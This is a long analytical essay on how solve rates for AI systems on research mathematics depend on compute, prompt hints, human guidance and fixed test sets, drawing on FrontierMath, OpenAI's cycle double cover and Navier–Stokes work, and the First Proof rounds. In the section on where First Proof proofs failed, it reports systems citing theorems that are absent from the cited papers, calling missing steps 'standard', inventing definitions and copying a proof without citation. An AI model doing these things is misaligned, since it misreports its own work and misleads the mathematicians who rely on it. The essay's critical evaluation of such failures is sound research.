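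### Why the solve rate is a curve

A system solves more problems with a larger budget, so its solve rate depends on the compute spent per problem, and a single percentage gives the rate at only one budget. The 9.3% from October is roughly the rate at three hours of Pro per problem, if the failures had the same budget as the successes. Brown made a similar point about the August results, saying that "test-time compute", the computation a model uses while working on a problem, could be pushed much further.

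Few such curves have been published for research mathematics, but two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, give the first two points of one. The model was tested on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which then had 48 extremely hard private problems with definite answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight (17%) across the two, so four problems were solved in both.

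If the two runs cost the same, each of the two solutions added by the second run cost three times as much as each of the six from the first. The comparison is imperfect because one run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch AI's own harness, and two runs on 48 problems give only a rough idea of how the number of solutions grows with spending. Still, one would expect some slowdown, since models tend to solve the problems that are easiest for them first.

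The October problems show how much compute each additional result could take on the upper part of such a curve. Suppose the October model's solve rate grew with the logarithm of compute, as coverage often did in the *Large Language Monkeys* study, and that ten times the compute added five percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. The model would then solve 200 more of the 4,000 problems. Giving each of the 3,628 unsolved problems another 30 hours would take about 109,000 hours, or 544 per additional result, compared with 32 per result for the first 372. Whatever the real gain, each additional result would take more than 32 hours on average unless the extra compute solved more than 3,400 of the remaining problems.

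A better model raises the whole curve. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all earlier runs of all models had together solved 13 of the same 48 problems (27%). GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 (31%) in one run, including four that no model had solved before. Older models might eventually have solved those four with many more attempts.

Two systems' curves can also cross. One system might solve 20% of a set at $10 per problem and 25% at $1,000, while another solves 10% at $10 and 40% at $1,000. The first is better for someone with thousands of routine questions, and the second for someone with one important question and a large budget. Publishing only the $1,000 scores would make the second system look better for everyone.

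FrontierMath tests every model with the same token limit. At 660,000 tokens, Epoch AI's harness forces the model to submit an answer in its next message, and at a million it ends the conversation. A model that needs two million tokens to solve a problem will probably score zero on it. The shared limit makes the models' scores comparable, but the scores don't show what any model could do with a larger limit.

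### The two FrontierMath scores of o3

A well-known dispute over a mathematics score was partly about compute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased reasoning model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored around 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that the gap might be due to OpenAI using a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. OpenAI had used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, and Epoch AI had used a later one with 290. The model had also changed. OpenAI staff said the company had optimized the released o3 for everyday use and speed.

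Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals (about 19% to 31% for OpenAI's score and 7% to 14% for Epoch AI's) don't overlap. The change in problems might not fully explain it either. A model that solved 25% of 180 problems would have solved 45. If the later version had kept all 180 and added 110 that the model could not solve, its score would have been 45 of 290, or 16%. Some other difference, such as a smaller compute budget or a weaker model, would be needed to explain the rest of the drop to 10%.

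Each score could be accurate under its own test conditions. But people who bought access to o3 in April 2025 could not use the December version with its compute budget, so Epoch AI's figure was the better guide to the results they would get.

Neither score is very informative about current models, and the test itself has changed. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 43 are in Tier 4. Scores on the first version, including the 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the second. OpenAI said in October that it had expanded its work on open problems because performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to Free Press Journal. When most models score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer show what additional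 compute achieves.

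## Establishing what people supplied through prompts and guidance

Two laboratories can give their systems the same problem and compute budget but very different amounts of help. One prompt might contain only the conjecture. Another might add that the conjecture is true, name a theorem to start from and list the mistakes that made earlier attempts fail. A success with the fuller prompt is partly due to the people who wrote it, so a solve rate needs a rule for what prompts may contain as well as a rule for what counts as solved.

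### What a prompt can carry besides the problem

The table gives an example of each main kind of help. Three come from OpenAI's work on the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that its model settled in July 2026.

| Kind of help | Example | What a success leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer | OpenAI told its model to assume that the cycle double cover conjecture has a proof | Whether the system would have tried to prove or disprove it |
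| A method or hint | Huang and Yang gave a short hint on two olympiad problems | Whether the system would have found the approach |
| Key references | A mathematician attaches the paper with the crucial lemma | Whether the system would have found the paper and seen its relevance |
| Partial results | OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents a new proof about the Euler equations | Whether those agents could have solved the problem without it |
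| A plan for dividing the work | OpenAI told its model how to manage 64 agents | Whether the system can organize a long search |
| Encouragement | OpenAI told its model to work for at least eight hours | How the system does when someone simply asks |
| News that a solution exists | OpenAI staff heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems | Whether the laboratory would have tried the problem |
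| Corrections | Ernest Ryu fed the correct steps of failed proofs back to ChatGPT | Whether the system can find its own mistakes |

The length of a hint is a poor guide to its value. Suppose a proof takes seven steps, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each of six steps right but only a 12% chance of finding the other one. It succeeds in 8.8% of attempts (0.95⁶ × 0.12). A sentence in the prompt that supplies the hard step raises this rate to 74%, while one that supplies an easy step raises it only to 9.3%.

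Knowing the expected answer can also raise the chance of success a lot. Suppose a laboratory can make 40 attempts, and each attempt in the right direction has a 5% chance of success. If it makes 20 attempts to prove the conjecture and 20 to disprove it, its chance of success is 64%. If it already knows whether the conjecture is true, it can make all 40 attempts in the right direction, and its chance rises to 87%. But a published prompt that names the right answer doesn't show that anyone knew it beforehand. The laboratory may have run one prompt for each direction and published the one that worked, in which case the count should include the attempts from both.

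Encouragement contains no mathematics and mainly affects how much compute the model uses before it stops. Anthropic's staff used it in July while searching for weaknesses in cryptography. Willison quoted one of their prompts, which included the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". A proof that follows such a prompt is still the system's own, but someone who asks only once, without encouragement, may see a lower solve rate.

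News that a solution exists mostly affects which problem people choose. Suppose a laboratory thinks a $1 million effort has a 2% chance of solving a famous problem, so it expects to spend $50 million per success. If it hears that a rival's system has solved the problem and raises its estimate to 40%, the expected cost per success falls to $2.5 million. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumor of a bug may now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents, as the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had pointed out. Problems chosen after such news should have a higher solve rate than problems chosen without it, even if no mathematical idea has leaked.

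Corrections can help a model a great deal without adding any new mathematics. If an expert tells a model that step 3 of its proof fails, the expert has checked that step for it. Even a suggestion to try again means that someone has judged the last attempt inadequate. During First Proof, OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that their model retry certain strategies.

### A published scale for the human role

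Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose separate scales for how people and AI systems formulated a problem, solved it, verified the solution and wrote it up. The first two scales are the ones that matter for a solve rate:

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| F-0 | People gave the system a specific problem |
| F-1 | People gave a broad question, and the system proposed a subproblem or reformulation that changed the direction of the work |
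| F-2 | The system identified the question itself, with only broad guidance about the field, and explained why it was new and significant |
| S-0 | Someone sent the problem, perhaps with references or a partial derivation, and at most a few brief follow-ups |
| S-1 | People and the system exchanged ideas repeatedly, with people spotting errors and choosing directions |
| S-2 | The system worked in an automatic loop with tools, evaluators or several agents |

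The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude, seems to be F-0, because the problem was already famous, and S-1, because Alpöge guided the search. The cycle double cover and Navier–Stokes results are F-0 and S-2.

The S levels describe different ways of working and aren't ordered by autonomy. People are more involved in S-1 than in S-0 or S-2. The levels are also broad. S-0 covers both a problem sent on its own and one sent with half a proof. S-2 covers runs that people start and leave alone, as well as runs that they redirect for days. So a reader who knows the level still needs to find out what mathematics the prompt contained and how often people stepped in later.

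Tian and Narayanan advise against dividing credit by percentage, because time spent, number of proof steps and originality can give very different splits. They prefer that authors identify the parts AI supplied, such as a lemma or a construction. They add that a short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it overcame the main obstacle, as the seven-step example illustrates.

### The cycle double cover prompt

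On 10 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, along with the full two-page prompt. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of loops that together pass along each edge exactly twice.

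OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* begins with careful definitions and then tells the model to assume "that a complete affirmative proof exists". Nobody knew this at the time, so the instruction was a guess that would have misled the model if the conjecture had been false. The prompt also rules out lesser results, including proofs for special kinds of graph and reductions to another unproved conjecture.

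Much of the rest of the prompt is about managing up to 64 agents. OpenAI told the model to start with varied approaches and not to tell most agents which one was the favorite, so that they wouldn't all converge on the same dead end. If an approach came to depend on a missing lemma as hard as a major theorem, the model was to mark the approach as blocked and reopen it only for a genuinely new idea. Other agents had to look for errors in every candidate proof, and the prompt lists some, such as mistaking a route that repeats an edge for a true loop, or assuming an equivalent form of the conjecture.

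OpenAI also told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, and not to answer that the problem was open. The model could search the web for standard theorems but not for a solution. The instructions partly conflict, because one passage calls for the strongest partial result if no complete proof survives, while a later one forbids returning any partial result.

The prompt contains very little mathematical help with the proof. It lists eleven kinds of approach, including "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", both of which the eventual proof uses. But most specialists would have put these two on such a list, and the prompt gives them no more emphasis than the other nine.

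OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* shows how much the model added to what mathematicians already knew. Earlier work had shown that it is enough to consider graphs in which three edges meet at every point, and how to label each edge of such a graph with a nonzero string of three bits so that the three strings at every point add up to zero, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The new step replaces each string with a pair of strings that add up to it, chosen so that at every point each of the eight possible strings appears in exactly two of the pairs or in none. The edges whose pairs contain a given string then form separate loops, and each edge lies on two loops because its pair has two members.

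Finding suitable pairs at a single point is easy, but making the two ends of every edge agree is hard, and the proof does this with about a page of linear algebra. The prompt contains none of that argument. This supports OpenAI's statement that the proof is "entirely due to" the model, as long as the statement refers to the new argument and not the theorems it uses. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations, according to a report on the proof by the news site The Decoder.

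In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) thinks that experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls must have written the prompt. The prompt's list of likely errors would have helped the system reject false proofs, so it may have raised the system's precision more than its chance of finding the right idea. A user without the experts' knowledge couldn't have written the same list.

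Boldt praises OpenAI for releasing the prompt but objects that the company did not reveal the model's version. OpenAI did give the name, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, so the objection presumably concerns the exact build. The prompt also refers to a harness feature called "multiagent v2" without describing it. OpenAI's two documents omit the agents' messages, the number of runs, any prompts that failed, and any other problems on which staff tried the same instructions. The prompt opens with the heading "Current task statement" and forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that OpenAI adapted it from a reusable template and may well have tried it on other problems.

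### How much the wording matters

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* opens by suggesting that the proof required only telling the model not to give up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the magazine that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to get the model to put in enough effort. That explanation is plausible because many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a problem by citing earlier human failures.

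One successful run can't establish whether the prompt's instructions helped. The model found the proof in just under an hour, so the demand for eight hours of work didn't make it work that long, although the demand may have stopped it from quitting after ten minutes. The instructions for managing agents or the list of errors may have mattered more, or the model might have proved the conjecture from a one-line prompt. OpenAI would have to run the same model many times with and without each instruction to find out.

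Such a test needs a lot of problems. If an instruction raised the solve rate from 10% to 30%, a laboratory would need about 60 problems for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, it would need about 680 for each. It could use fewer if it tested both versions on the same problems and started every run fresh.

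Evidence this clean is scarce for research-level mathematics. In early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compared two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness. The harnesses differed as well as the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. At most, it shows that the whole setup around a model can greatly affect its score.

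Until someone runs better tests, laboratories can at least report hinted problems separately. Huang and Yang's system solved five of six olympiad problems, with hints on two of the six, so it solved at least three of the four problems without hints. That result better indicates how the system would do alone, though four problems are far too few for a reliable rate.

### Guidance during the Navier–Stokes work

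In the cycle double cover run, OpenAI told the model which answer to expect. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI staff gave the four versions of the official problem to separate groups of agents. A proof of any one version settles the problem. Versions A and B claim that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, while C and D claim that it can break down and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The successful group established C and D. The staff therefore didn't need to know the answer in advance, but they needed enough compute to search in both directions.

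They intervened repeatedly after that. They reassigned agents, added the Euler result to the prompts, updated the model and encouraged groups to try different approaches. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to prepare the follow-up prompts that shared insights between groups. The group that found the solution received this guidance.

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Alpöge in a text message that the model had found the proof "with very little human input". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputes this. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both accounts and Bubeck's later comment that the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics.

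The two accounts may partly describe different kinds of input. OpenAI says its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so its staff may have supplied little or no mathematics. But they decided which problem should get most of the agents, which result might help and when to share ideas between groups. Someone who gave the same model a single prompt would have to make those decisions or build a harness to make them. One success with this much human direction is weak evidence about how often the model would solve such a problem by itself.

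### Where the Navier–Stokes ideas came from

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for about a year, in what they describe as a personal collaboration. They built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had tried to make the equations break down by applying an outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether the flow can break down. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge used this approach to show that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They published on 8 September, hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

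Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI started its effort only after hearing of the pair's work, and then took the forced route they had quietly chosen. Buckmaster also says that the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. But Buckmaster wrote in the same statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

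OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have confirmed that a rumor prompted the effort, but the company denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. Noam Brown of OpenAI added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. At a press briefing that Scientific American attended, Bubeck said that the model had solved its version of the Euler problem by totally different means. However, the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

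OpenAI has been less consistent about training data. On 8 September it said it was "unlikely" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. A day later it told The New York Times it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system, including through training. That period covers the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the year's work, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI has also said that it began training the new model on 28 August, thirteen days after the breakthrough. Buckmaster publicly queried that statement in a message reproduced in eChai's *Tristan Buckmaster's post* (2026).

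It is also unclear how much the rumor revealed. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from both sides, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI heard that in the rumor's original version, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true". If that meant the motion always stays smooth, the rumor contradicted the answer OpenAI found. But Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI's system had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", though he called it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's sessions. The post doesn't give a source for either claim. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rumored strategy.

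Both proofs use a force, but this is only weak evidence that ideas passed from the pair to OpenAI. Versions C and D allow a force, so any group of agents working on them had a reason to consider one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. It would be stronger evidence if both proofs contained an unusual construction that appeared in the pair's drafts but nowhere in the earlier literature. Even then, two systems might have found it separately. Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, in July, and Boldt cites a post by Aaron Lou reporting that an internal OpenAI model had independently found essentially the same one.

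OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts. These could show whether staff had typed in one of the pair's ideas, but an idea can reach an agent in other ways:

| Possible route | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Staff put the idea in a prompt | Every prompt, including the follow-ups that Codex helped to prepare |
| An agent read it in a document | The stored copy of the internet and a log of what the agents opened |
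| The model learned it in training | A search of the training data for the pair's drafts, or a repeat of the work with a model trained before those drafts existed |

If none of these turned up the idea, the agents most likely worked it out themselves. TNW suggests that three facts would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and whether the company releases the agents' logs.

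The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck says this concerned only a proposed rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, and denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's work. Nobody independent has checked either account of the conversations, and neither would change the solve rate.

### Raw and summarized reasoning traces

A raw reasoning trace could help settle some questions that a prompt leaves open. If the trace includes tool use, it shows which papers the agent opened and when. It also shows the approaches the agent abandoned, which help a reader judge whether it had a reliable method or happened on the right idea after hundreds of failures. The trace would also show any outside hint that arrived partway through, such as a message from staff.

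Even an accurate summary can leave out how a model reached a proof. Suppose a model tries 40 approaches, reads a paper that contains the key lemma and then finishes the proof. The summary might describe only the lemma and the final argument, so readers couldn't tell that the lemma came from the paper or that the model had failed 39 times.

Even a complete raw trace can't show everything about where an idea came from. The Aletheia team warned, about its own results, that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without mentioning a source. The trace would look the same as if the model had invented the argument.

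OpenAI has released different parts of the record for different results. Boldt notes that for the unit-distance disproof in May, OpenAI published a document of the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), but not the exact prompt, the model version or any harness. For the cycle double cover proof in July, it published the prompt, but Boldt lists no reasoning document. Readers can therefore look for abandoned approaches in the May result and for human hints in the July one, but they can't check either result for both.

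In its October announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for publishing summaries instead of raw traces. One possible reason is length, since the 130 billion output tokens from the Navier–Stokes work would take about 740 years to read, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. But nobody would need to read them all, because a program could search them for the first mention of a particular paper or construction. Tian and Narayanan recommend keeping a detailed machine-readable record alongside a shorter explanation for people. A laboratory might also worry that competitors would train models on raw traces, but it could still show them to a few outside reviewers in confidence.

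### The ten summaries from October

OpenAI's October announcement and TechSpot both mention ten summaries of the model's reasoning but no prompts. Leech and colleagues, who link to the repository that holds the papers, report that the same ten results also come with their prompts. These accounts are compatible because OpenAI introduced its extra material with "These include", so its list may be incomplete. The more specific report is probably right, which would mean that 362 of the 372 results (97%) have neither a prompt nor a summary.

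We can't infer much about the rest from ten prompts. Even if the ten were a random sample and none contained a mathematical hint, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all the prompts with hints would run from 0% to 28%. That interval doesn't apply if OpenAI picked the ten prompts for their interest or clarity.

Dent reported OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This also doesn't establish what people supplied, because it gives the number of prompts but not their contents. The cycle double cover prompt was also a single prompt, and it was two pages long.

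In July, OpenAI told the model to assume that every conjecture had a proof. It is unlikely to have done so in October, since 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The October prompts may have left the model to decide whether to prove or disprove each conjecture. If they didn't, staff must have guessed which to attempt for each problem or had the model try both, and trying both would add to the number of attempts behind the 9.3% solve rate.

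## Comparing with tests whose problems were fixed in advance

OpenAI chose the roughly 4,000 problems behind its October results, and outsiders still don't know what was on the list. A test avoids this difficulty if people outside the laboratories choose the problems and fix the list before any laboratory runs its system. Nobody can then drop failures from the denominator or favor questions that suit a particular model. If the solutions are also unpublished, a system can't find them in the literature, whereas GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems in 2025.

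A fixed list of problems doesn't control the other things that affect a solve rate. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for claims about AI's ability, with blanks for the expense, the human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the work. Fixing the problems in advance helps only with the success rate. A laboratory could still make a thousand attempts at each problem or give its model a hint, and someone still has to grade the proofs. Such tests also tend to be small, because a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. If a system solves five problems out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its solve rate is 24% to 76%.

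### The 2025 olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year for the world's best high-school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported solving five of the six, for 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. That is a solve rate of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%.

The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its solutions, which is weaker evidence because the company chose the graders.

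Both companies said that their models had kept to the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. This does little to limit compute, since a laboratory can run many copies of a model at once. Google said that its version of Gemini Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel. Google had also given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on olympiad questions. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access. Neither company said how many candidate solutions its model produced for each one submitted. That number could matter a lot. In MathArena's test on the same six problems, picking the best of 32 solutions may have tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

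In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the olympiad medals were headline news. Sixteen months later, with the Riemann hypothesis proved, olympiad problems are probably too easy to tell the best systems apart.

### First Proof's first round

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger projects. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

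AI systems had already seen some of the questions. The organizers tried about 20 candidate questions on public models from Google and OpenAI, partly to find the limits of what the models could do. They switched off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the queries for three days and OpenAI for 30.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the questions and posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six were probably correct, according to Scientific American. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), because the proof for problem 2 had turned out to be wrong. Several other attempts were still under review.

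Five correct answers to ten problems is a solve rate of 50%. Precision is also 50% if every posted attempt counts as a proposed solution. If only the six that OpenAI vouched for count, precision is 83%, but that figure is partly due to the people who chose the six.

The five successes are a combined total for several versions of the model, so 50% is also not the chance that one version would solve such a problem in one attempt. OpenAI was still training the model that week. James Lee, a researcher there, said that it could already solve problems 9 and 10 at the start. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Staff also suggested retries, picked among attempts, and passed text between the model and ChatGPT to check and polish the proofs.

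Scientific American reported that OpenAI's models had received "expert feedback", although First Proof's rules disallowed human mathematical input or prodding. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI". The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's researchers hadn't kept clear records of the transcripts.

OpenAI replied that it had run the model "with limited human supervision". It conceded that the work was "a fast sprint" and "not as clean as we would like", and said it hoped to discuss a more rigorous evaluation with the organizers. It also published example prompts meant to simulate what its staff had typed, but these are a poor substitute for the originals.

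The organizers had asked participants to "ideally" share complete transcripts, and later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. OpenAI's 50% is a rate for a model and OpenAI staff working together, whether or not OpenAI broke a rule. Public models scored 20% in the organizers' own trial, with one attempt per question and no help. The gap between the two figures reflects extra attempts and human help as well as a better model.

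### What abstaining is worth

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the agent from the Erdős study, on the same ten questions. Aletheia answered only some of them. Skipping questions can't raise a system's solve rate, but it raises precision if the system would usually have gotten them wrong.

The table shows three ways to get five questions right, assuming a specialist charges $1,000 to check each proof. The first row matches OpenAI's ten attempts, and the other two are invented.

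| Answers put forward | Right | Solve rate | Precision | Checking cost per right proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | $2,000 |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 83% | $1,200 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 100% | $1,000 |

A user who gets no answer can also try another tool straight away, while a convincing wrong proof may take days to refute. Scientific American described most of the public submissions to the first round as "very convincing nonsense".

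Precision also depends on whether one counts problems or proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two Aletheia proofs for problem 7, one invalid and one valid. If one valid proof is enough to count a problem as solved, Aletheia solved problem 7, but its precision per proof was only 50%. A mathematician who read only the invalid proof would have been misled. The fatal error was well hidden, and GPT-5.4, used as a checker, had trouble formulating a precise disproof. To test the checker fairly, the researchers had to shorten the proof and add an unstated convention of the field to the problem.

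### A second round under the organizers' control

For the second round the organizers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, list the main changes:

| | First round, February 2026 | Second round, March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof |
| Which systems could enter | Any | Public models, or open-source harnesses that call them |
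| Absence of human help | Not verified | Nearly guaranteed |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution |

Each system got the ten problems once, with no further interaction, and had 24 hours to return its solutions. The organizers fixed the number of runs but not the number of tokens, though they required a token log as a record of compute.

Before choosing the problems, the organizers had each problem's authors try it on several public models, under an agreement that the providers would keep no data. None of those models solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes. The organizers dropped two other candidates because a model had found an easy route to the answer through published work, and dropping such problems makes the remaining set harder. If both had stayed in, a system that solved them and six of the final ten would have scored 67% (8 of 12)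 instead of 60%.

Thirty referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution with a mathematical error could get minor revisions only if the referee would trust a specialist to fix the error without another review. The editors, who knew which system had written each solution, turned the recommendations into one decision per solution. They published the reports, so anyone can check those decisions.

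Flawless solutions and those needing minor revisions count as passes:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, single prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

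ProofCouncil has only nine grades because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main base model, solved that problem flawlessly, so the organizers thought ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. This is why reports of the round, including Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, give the best score as six or seven. For someone who wants to know how the product performs, service failures included, the score is six. Momus's developers also reported that at least four of its calls to the underlying model showed signs of corruption.

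Together, the four systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed all seven. A headline of "AI solves seven of ten" would be accurate, but to get that result a user would have had to run several systems and know which answer to trust.

The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its base model, and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as the single prompt. It passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, 3 and 5, and its proof for problem 5 used a new approach that impressed the referees. The cost per problem passed was $23 for ChatGPT, $531 for ProofCouncil and $960 for UCLA. Ten problems are too few to show which harness is better, but the UCLA result shows that a harness can multiply the cost without raising the score.

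Even with expert grading, what counts as solved is debatable. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. Nobody knows the full answer, and the authors' own solution covers only probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of fractions and found counterexamples for most probabilities above one third. This partial answer counts as a pass because all three referees asked for only minor revisions.

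### Where the proofs failed

The referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. Some solutions called the missing step "standard", and others cited papers that didn't contain it. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, for a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, but the theorem is not in that paper. Momus invented a definition for problem 10 and tried to prove false statements on problems 1 and 8.

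OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT may have encouraged such answers, because it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Other systems sometimes reported that they had not solved a problem. ProofCouncil's partial solution to problem 4, for example, stated clearly that the result was not proved. If that partial solution doesn't count as an answer, ProofCouncil's precision rises from 67% (6 of 9) to 75% (6 of 8).

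Three systems solved problem 2, about an abstract version of a paper Möbius band, by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem. ProofCouncil followed his proof line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it. Schwartz had written beforehand that someone who didn't know the earlier proof might work on the problem for years, but that a good graduate student who knew it could solve the problem fairly quickly. Keeping a solution unpublished prevents systems from copying it, but they can still adapt closely related proofs that have been published. Solving problem 2 is therefore better evidence that a system can adapt a known argument than that it can find a new one.

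How long people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI would solve it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, but two systems solved it flawlessly. Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. So a solve rate on problems that "take experts weeks" may not hold for other problems that take experts just as long.

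### The third round

The newest round, in October 2026, used ten new problems whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now with GPT-6 Astra as its main base model, solved nine of them for $1,888. Astra solved seven when prompted directly, for $36. The interval for nine of ten is 60% to 98%, and for seven of ten it is 40% to 89%.

First Proof described each score as two more than in June, counting the problem ProofCouncil lost to technical errors as solved. The problems were also different. If the June and October models were equally good and the two sets equally hard, a gap as large as five versus seven would still occur about 65% of the time. Other evidence suggests the newer model is probably better, but these two scores are weak evidence of that. The fall in cost is clearer, from $117 for five solutions in June to $36 for seven in October.

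A comparison within the round is stronger, because every system had the same problems. Humanize, a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the ten problems, while Astra solved seven. If the two systems were equally good, all seven problems that only one of them solved would go to the same system just 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁷). Ten problems are therefore enough to detect a gap this wide, though the result doesn't show whether the weakness lies in Kimi K3 or in the harness.

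The organizers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a question blank rather than answer it wrongly. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and a blank earns nothing. A system with probability *p* of being right can expect 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost three points, the threshold would be 75%. A system can gain from such a rule only if it can tell its good proofs from its bad ones. The chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, left some of the problems unanswered.

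Correctness was only one of three scores. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems were in the test, donated to First Proof, which says it used the money only for scientific and outreach activities.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof's problems all have known solutions. Epoch AI has built tests from problems nobody had solved. These tests measure more directly whether AI can add to mathematics, but there are no known answers to grade against.

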